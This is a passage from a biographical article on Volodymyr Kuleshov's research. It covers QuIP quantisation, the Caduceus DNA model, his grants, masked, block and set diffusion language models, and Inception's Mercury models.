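At two bits, the model did no better than guessing with OPTQ but kept most of its ability with QuIP, though its perplexity nearly doubled. Most of that increase came in going from three bits to two. Nearly all of QuIP's improvement over older methods came from the mixing. OPT-30B has a perplexity of 9.56 at full precision. Plain nearest rounding to two bits raised it to 41,548, mixing first brought it down to 12.04, and adding the column-by-column correction only lowered it to 11.48. QuIP was slower than OPTQ, taking 81 milliseconds per token on OPT-66B compared with 53.

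A successor, QuIP#, has overtaken the original method. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), it replaces the random mixtures with a randomised Hadamard transform and uses vector quantisation. The four-number mixture above is a small Hadamard transform, which is fast because it needs only additions and subtractions apart from the final scaling. Vector quantisation rounds several weights together to the nearest entry in a shared list, so the available combinations need not form a regular grid. The 2024 paper used QuIP to measure how small a compressed model's file becomes, as part of a theoretical guarantee about how well the model will do on new text.

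### A DNA model for both strands

Caduceus applied the methods of language modelling to DNA, which Kuleshov had studied for his doctorate. The two strands of DNA carry the same information in different forms. A always pairs with T and C with G, and the strands run in opposite directions, so AACG on one strand is matched by its "reverse complement", CGTT, on the other. A laboratory may sequence either strand, but an ordinary neural network treats the two as unrelated strings and may give different answers for the same piece of DNA.

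Schiff, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Caduceus*, built a model that cannot do this. The property they wanted is equivariance. If RC stands for taking the reverse complement and *f* for the model, then

*f*(RC(*x*)) = RC(*f*(*x*)).

Suppose the model is given AA?G and predicts a 70% chance that the hidden base is C. On the other strand, the same stretch is C?TT, and the model must predict a 70% chance that the hidden base is G.

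Caduceus builds on Mamba, a type of network developed by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who also co-authored the Caduceus paper. Mamba reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the sequence's length. Transformers, which most language models use, compare every position with every other, which for 131,000 bases means about 17 billion pairs. Long sequences matter in genetics because DNA up to a million bases away from a gene can affect its activity.

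Schiff and colleagues changed Mamba in two ways:

1. Mamba reads only from left to right, but bases on both sides of a site affect its function. The new version, BiMamba, reads the sequence once forwards and once backwards and adds the results. Both readings share most of their weights, so the model stays small.
2. For equivariance, MambaDNA splits the numbers that describe each position into two halves. It processes one half as it stands and the other as a reverse complement, using the same weights, then turns the second result back and joins the two.

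The symmetry follows from how the model represents DNA. Each base is a row of four numbers in the order A, C, G, T, with a 1 for the base present and 0 for the rest. Reversing a row swaps A with T and C with G, so reversing every row and the order of the sequence gives the reverse complement. When MambaDNA receives the other strand, its two halves change places, and the output is the reverse complement of the output for the first strand.

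The team trained the model on the human reference genome by hiding bases and having it predict them. They also made a simpler version, Caduceus-Ph, without built-in symmetry. They trained it on both strands, and to make a final prediction it runs once on each strand and averages the results.

The simpler version beat the one with built-in symmetry (Caduceus-PS) on 16 of 18 short-sequence tasks, such as finding the regions that switch genes on. It also had the best score of any model on 8 of them, with 1.9 million weights against 500 million for the largest competitor, Nucleotide Transformer v2. Nucleotide Transformer v2 was clearly better at finding splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin the RNA copy of a gene, with 98% accuracy against 94% on the combined task. On another set of eight short-sequence tasks, averaging over strands improved the results on seven, but by at most 1.3 percentage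 points.

Caduceus-PS, the version with built-in symmetry, did better at predicting whether a single-letter mutation changes how active a gene is. Training a model to fill in hidden bases helps with this task indirectly. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a change to which the model assigns a very low probability is more likely to matter. Schiff and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of 5,000 mutations, separately for those near a gene's starting point and those far from it. Caduceus-PS outperformed Nucleotide Transformer v2, especially at long distances. Beyond 100,000 bases, it also beat Enformer, a much larger model trained directly on gene activity.

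Part of that lead probably comes from how much DNA each model could process at once. Caduceus could process 131,000 bases, while transformer models of this kind were limited to about 12,000. But Caduceus also beat HyenaDNA, a one-directional model with the same input length, so input length does not explain everything.

*CodonMoE* (2025), a paper on applying DNA models to messenger RNA, describes Caduceus as often outperforming significantly larger models. Schiff and Kuleshov have since worked with the team behind Nucleotide Transformer on a 2025 model that covers many species. It has billions of weights and was trained on more than a trillion tokens of DNA. The survey by Kuleshov and colleagues cites this model and classifies it as masked diffusion.

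### Grants and awards

The group's largest known grants were also for genetics. In 2022 the National Science Foundation gave Kuleshov a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career professors who combine research with teaching. The American Technion Society reported that the award was worth $400,000 to $600,000 over five years and would fund mathematical models of genomes, which could help trace ancestry and find the genetic causes of disease. The money also supported work outside genetics, since the Caduceus and QuIP papers both acknowledge the award and QuIP has no particular connection with the field.

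The National Institutes of Health followed in 2023 with a MIRA grant that runs until July 2028. NIH's project record, *Next-Generation Algorithms in Statistical Genetics Based on Modern Machine Learning*, lists $407,754 for the 2024 fiscal year. At that rate, the grant would total about $2 million over its full term. The plan includes software for phasing, the subject of Kuleshov's first genomics papers, and for estimating a person's risk of disease from genes and environment together. It also covers the analysis of genome-wide association studies, whose published results Kuleshov had earlier collected automatically. Caduceus and QuIP also acknowledge this grant.

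*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, by Morris, Kuleshov, Vitaly Shmatikov and Rush (2023), won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2023 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, according to a Cornell Tech notice summarised by Rigby in *Researchers Win Award for Study on Text Embedding Privacy Risks*. Many search systems store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The paper studied how to reconstruct the full original text from embeddings. As its title states, they reveal almost as much as the text itself, although a company might consider them safe to share because nobody can read them. The National Science Foundation's repository entry for the paper lists the CAREER award among its sources of funding.

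In 2025 Kuleshov received a Google Research Scholar award for the project "Fast, Controllable & Performant Discrete Diffusion Language Models", according to Google Research's *Research Scholar Program recipients*. Gu and Dao received awards in the same category for work on the design of large models.

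## Diffusion language models, Inception and the present role

Kuleshov's main subject since 2024 has been an alternative to the way most chatbots write. An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time. It splits the probability of a text *x* of *n* tokens into one factor per token,

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁),

and runs the whole network once for each factor. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 runs, and each has to wait for the one before. The model also never returns to a token it has written, so an early mistake stays in the text and can lead to others. A diffusion language model instead starts from a masked or random sequence and refines it over several steps. If it settles ten tokens per step, the same text takes 100 runs.

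Diffusion became popular in image generators, which learn to remove random noise from pixels. Noise can make a pixel slightly too bright, but there is no obvious way to make a word slightly noisy, so masked diffusion hides tokens instead of adding noise.

### Masked diffusion

Kuleshov's group published its version, MDLM, in 2024. As Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe it, training repeats four steps:

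1. Take a text from the training data and draw a masking rate *t* at random between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with probability *t*, independently of the others.
3. Have the network predict every hidden token from the visible ones.
4. Calculate the loss and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

To write, the model starts with every token hidden, predicts them all, keeps a few of the predictions, and repeats until nothing is hidden. The loss is

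average over *t* of (1/*t*) × sum over hidden tokens of −log *p*(true token | visible tokens).

Suppose *t* is 0.5 and two tokens of a four-token text are hidden. If the model assigns the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 2 × (0.69 + 1.39) ≈ 4.16. The sum is doubled to estimate the loss for the whole text, because only about half the tokens are hidden and counted when *t* is 0.5. Averaged over the four tokens, the loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.8.

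Google trained BERT, a 2018 model for analysing text, in the same way but without the weights and with a fixed share of the tokens hidden. Varying that share from almost none to all of the tokens lets the model generate text from nothing. The average loss is also at least the text's true negative log-probability under the model, so a perplexity calculated from it is an upper limit on the model's true perplexity.

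| Training data | Autoregressive perplexity | MDLM perplexity (at most) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Words, 33 billion tokens | 22.32 | 27.04 | 21% |
| One Billion Words, 327 billion tokens | 20.86 | 23.00 | 10% |
| OpenWebText, 262 billion tokens | 17.54 | 23.21 | 32% |

The best earlier diffusion model, SEDD, which Stefano Ermon co-developed, reached 32.79 in the first of these settings. MDLM did better than the autoregressive model on some kinds of text it had not been trained on, such as medical papers (41.89 against 49.01), but worse on news (61.15 against 52.09).

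Most of the progress came from engineering. D3PM, a 2021 model, had a perplexity of 76.90 on One Billion Words. Sahoo and colleagues lowered this to 28.51 by rebuilding the model with a larger vocabulary, a modern transformer and a more numerically stable loss. Their mathematical simplifications lowered it only a little further, to 27.04. The rebuilt model was also larger, with 110 million parameters instead of 70 million, which explains part of the improvement. Two other teams derived a similar loss at about the same time.

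The main attraction of diffusion is speed, which comes from filling in several tokens at once. MDLM makes errors when it does this because it chooses each token independently. Suppose "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely. If MDLM fills in both words in the same step, it chooses between "she" and "they" with equal odds, and separately between "sells" and "sell", so half of its outputs are "she sell" or "they sells". It can't correct these errors because it never changes a token after filling it in.

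The group later developed remasking, which hides some finished tokens again so that the model can replace them. In the October 2026 survey, Kuleshov and colleagues report that remasking raised the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.04 for plain masked diffusion to 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66 with 4,096. An autoregressive model scored 0.76. The extra steps improve quality but sacrifice much of the speed. To recover some of it, developers train a model on its own outputs to do the work of two steps in one. Each repetition of this training halves the number of steps.

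### Blocks and sets

MDLM was also designed for texts of a fixed length, and it had to reprocess the entire text at every step. Autoregressive models avoid this reprocessing by caching the intermediate results for each finished token, known as keys and values, and reusing them for later tokens. In MDLM, every token's results depend on every other token, including those still hidden, so cached results would go out of date.

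*Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems by generating blocks of tokens from left to right and using diffusion only within each block. Finished blocks don't change, so the model can cache them, and it can add as many blocks as the text needs. The longest of 500 samples had 9,982 tokens, while SEDD stopped at its training length of 1,024.

Block diffusion also reduced perplexity. On OpenWebText, after training on 524 billion tokens, it reached 22.27 with blocks of 16 tokens and 20.73 with blocks of 4, compared with 22.98 for MDLM. The autoregressive model's perplexity was still much lower, at 17.54.

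One experiment helped explain why diffusion lagged behind autoregression. With blocks of a single token, block diffusion should be equivalent to autoregression, but its perplexity on One Billion Words was 25.56, compared with 22.88 for the autoregressive model. Random masking hid only half the tokens on average, so each batch provided half as many predictions to learn from and the updates were noisier. When the team hid every token, the difference disappeared. For larger blocks, they avoided masking rates close to 0 or 1, from which the model learns little. Training still took up to twice as long as for ordinary diffusion, and using small blocks loses much of diffusion's parallelism.

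The model must also finish each block before starting the next, which is a disadvantage when filling a gap in the middle of a text. In July 2026, Arriola and Kuleshov published *Set Diffusion*, which replaced blocks with sets of tokens that can be anywhere in the text. Each position gets a random time at which the model may fill it in, and earlier positions tend to get earlier times. One setting controls this tendency, from strict left-to-right order to completely random order. The model also updates its cache after every step instead of after every block.

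They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Problems solved | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 75.7% | 67.2 |
| Set diffusion, window of up to 8 tokens | 66.4% | 60.4 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | 63.5% | 55.4 |
| MDLM | 6.4% | 24.5 |

The diffusion models took as many steps as there were tokens, so these are their lowest speeds. Taking fewer steps makes them faster but tends to make them less accurate. With as many steps as tokens, set diffusion was better than block diffusion but worse than autoregression on both measures.

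Set diffusion also beat block diffusion at restoring a missing sentence in a five-sentence story. It scored 11.6 for word overlap with the original, against 9.2 for block diffusion, and was about 25% faster. MDLM scored 14.5 but ran at about half the speed of set diffusion.

### Inception and the Mercury models

Kuleshov founded Inception in 2024 with Ermon, a collaborator since the calibration research, and Aditya Grover of UCLA. Menlo Ventures' *From the Lab to the Frontier* (2026), an investor's account based on an interview with the three founders, traces the company to a diffusion model from Ermon's lab that it says matched autoregressive quality and ran ten times faster. If this refers to SEDD, "matched" overstates the result, since Sahoo and colleagues measured SEDD's perplexity on OpenWebText at 24.10, compared with 17.54 for an autoregressive model (lower is better).

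The founders wanted to build much larger models, which required more computing power, money and engineers than a university could provide. Menlo Ventures led a funding round for Inception in November 2025. The company's other backers include Eric Schmidt, Andrej Karpathy and Andrew Ng, according to its *We're building the next generation of LLMs*.

The company announced its first models, called Mercury, in February 2025. The technical report *Mercury* (2025) gives speeds for two coding models, measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on NVIDIA H100 chips. The smaller model produced 1,109 tokens per second and the larger 737, up to ten times the speed of other fast models of similar quality. Inception's *The Next Step for dLLMs* lists the price of an upgraded Mercury as $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens.

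Mercury 2, released in February 2026, could also reason through a problem before answering. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports a total response time of 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned on. Ermon says in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that usage had grown more than tenfold by the time Mercury 2.5 was released that September.

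Mercury 3 followed on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it produces 1,068 tokens per second and accepts up to a million tokens of input, compared with 260,000 for its predecessor. It outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that the model also beats Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash. All three competitors are their makers' fast, cheap models, so the results do not show that Mercury 3 matches the strongest autoregressive models.

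One of Inception's customers, TinyFish, compared Mercury 3 with a larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 50 live web-navigation tasks. Mercury 3 completed half of them, which TinyFish calls significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol completed. With so few tasks, the margin of error on Mercury 3's score is about 14 percentage points either way.

Mercury 3's standard price is $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount at launch. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, calculates that with the discount it costs the same as Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna for input and 35% less for output. At the standard price, it would therefore cost twice as much as they do for input and about 30% more for output. Ermon told Hiner that Inception hoped to make the launch price permanent.

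Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury but is about as fast. Newer chips may partly explain this, since Inception measured Mercury 2 on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Inception also used groups of Mercury 3 agents to improve the system, and they made it 16% faster in addition to the engineers' own work.

### Will diffusion replace autoregression?

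According to Menlo Ventures, Kuleshov and his two Inception co-founders believe that every large language model will eventually use diffusion. In the firm's account, Kuleshov compares diffusion with the transformer, which replaced older networks because it could process a whole training text in parallel. Diffusion would similarly let models generate text in parallel.

In the survey, Kuleshov and colleagues write that language models have recently improved mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and through longer reasoning before an answer. Both require generating enormous numbers of tokens, so a faster model can learn from more attempts in the same time, or consider more solutions in the time a user is willing to wait. They also argue that the most successful algorithms have been those best suited to the available hardware, and that diffusion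 is now "poised to win" on this count.

To run a model, a chip must load its weights from memory, and an H100 can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to load one byte. With 16-bit weights, an autoregressive model serving eight users at once does only about eight calculations per byte, so most of the chip's capacity is idle. Diffusion in blocks of 32 tokens raises this to about 256 for the same eight users. But an autoregressive model serving 256 users at once reaches roughly the same figure, so diffusion's advantage should be greatest when a chip serves few users or when each user needs a very fast answer.

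Training costs are the main evidence on the other side. A 2025 study by Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much training compute as autoregression to reach the same perplexity. Kuleshov co-supervised a re-examination of this figure, for which Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models. They first got a similar result with the older approach, then changed the scoring and the design:

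| Diffusion model | Training compute relative to autoregression |
|---|---|
| Full-text masked diffusion, scored with the upper limit | 17.8 times |
| Same models, scored exactly | 12.8 times |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 32 | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 times |

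The upper limit is equivalent to averaging over random orders of filling in the tokens, which no one uses in practice. Exact scoring follows the model's usual order, starting with the token it is most confident about. Separating the encoder and decoder reduces computation because the encoder processes the finished text and the decoder only fills in the current block. The original block diffusion runs both the finished text and the current block through the whole network, which roughly doubles the computation in a training step.

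These changes make the comparison fairer, but some of the improvement comes from giving up speed. Exact scoring assumes that the model reveals one token at a time, which loses the parallelism that makes diffusion attractive. Blocks of four tokens need the least extra training but allow at most four tokens per run. Wang and colleagues treat block sizes of 8 to 32 as the practical range, and there diffusion still needs 4.6 to 7.8 times the compute.

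The experiments were also small by commercial standards. In the fitted curves, diffusion models improve slightly faster with compute than autoregressive models, so the gap might narrow at larger scales. But the difference in rates is too small to extrapolate far, and the gap remained at three times the largest compute budget used to fit the curves.

In the survey, Kuleshov and colleagues respond to the 16-fold figure by noting that later studies have made training more efficient. They add that developers can avoid most of the training by converting a trained autoregressive model into a diffusion model. Google did this with DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, and NVIDIA with its Nemotron diffusion models, which generate text two to eight times faster than comparable autoregressive models. Conversion makes diffusion much easier to adopt, but as long as developers train autoregressive models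 first, diffusion replaces autoregression only in generating text.

The survey is more cautious than the founders' prediction. It acknowledges that diffusion models often lose quality when they generate quickly, and that nobody has yet trained one on the scale of the best autoregressive models. It leaves open whether diffusion can make models more intelligent as well as faster. Hiner thinks diffusion models could match the leading autoregressive ones within a year, but asks whether they will remain a niche product for applications that need instant answers. So far, the evidence supports diffusion as a faster way to run small and medium-sized models, but Kuleshov's larger prediction is untested.

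### Present role and public statements

In late 2026 Kuleshov appears to hold posts at both Cornell and Inception. A September 2026 profile lists both, though the October survey and the study by Wang and colleagues give only a Cornell affiliation. Menlo Ventures wrote in March that Inception's founders had walked away from tenure, but it also described their university posts as tenure-track, meaning they could lead to tenure. Kuleshov still supervises research and teaches. His online tutorial, *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026), is based on talks at the ICLR conference and lectures at a machine-learning summer school that year.

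It is unclear whether Kuleshov is on partial leave from Cornell, or whether he is still an assistant professor, as he was in 2022. Ermon is Inception's chief executive.

Kuleshov's papers on diffusion mention risks only briefly. The MDLM paper ends by noting that the work carries the "inherent risks and opportunities" of language modelling. The block diffusion paper lists false statements, copyright infringement, limited controllability and harmful outputs as problems the method shares with other generative models. The set diffusion paper uses the conference's standard statement that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Kuleshov does not appear to have made or signed any separate public statement on AI safety, risk or regulation.
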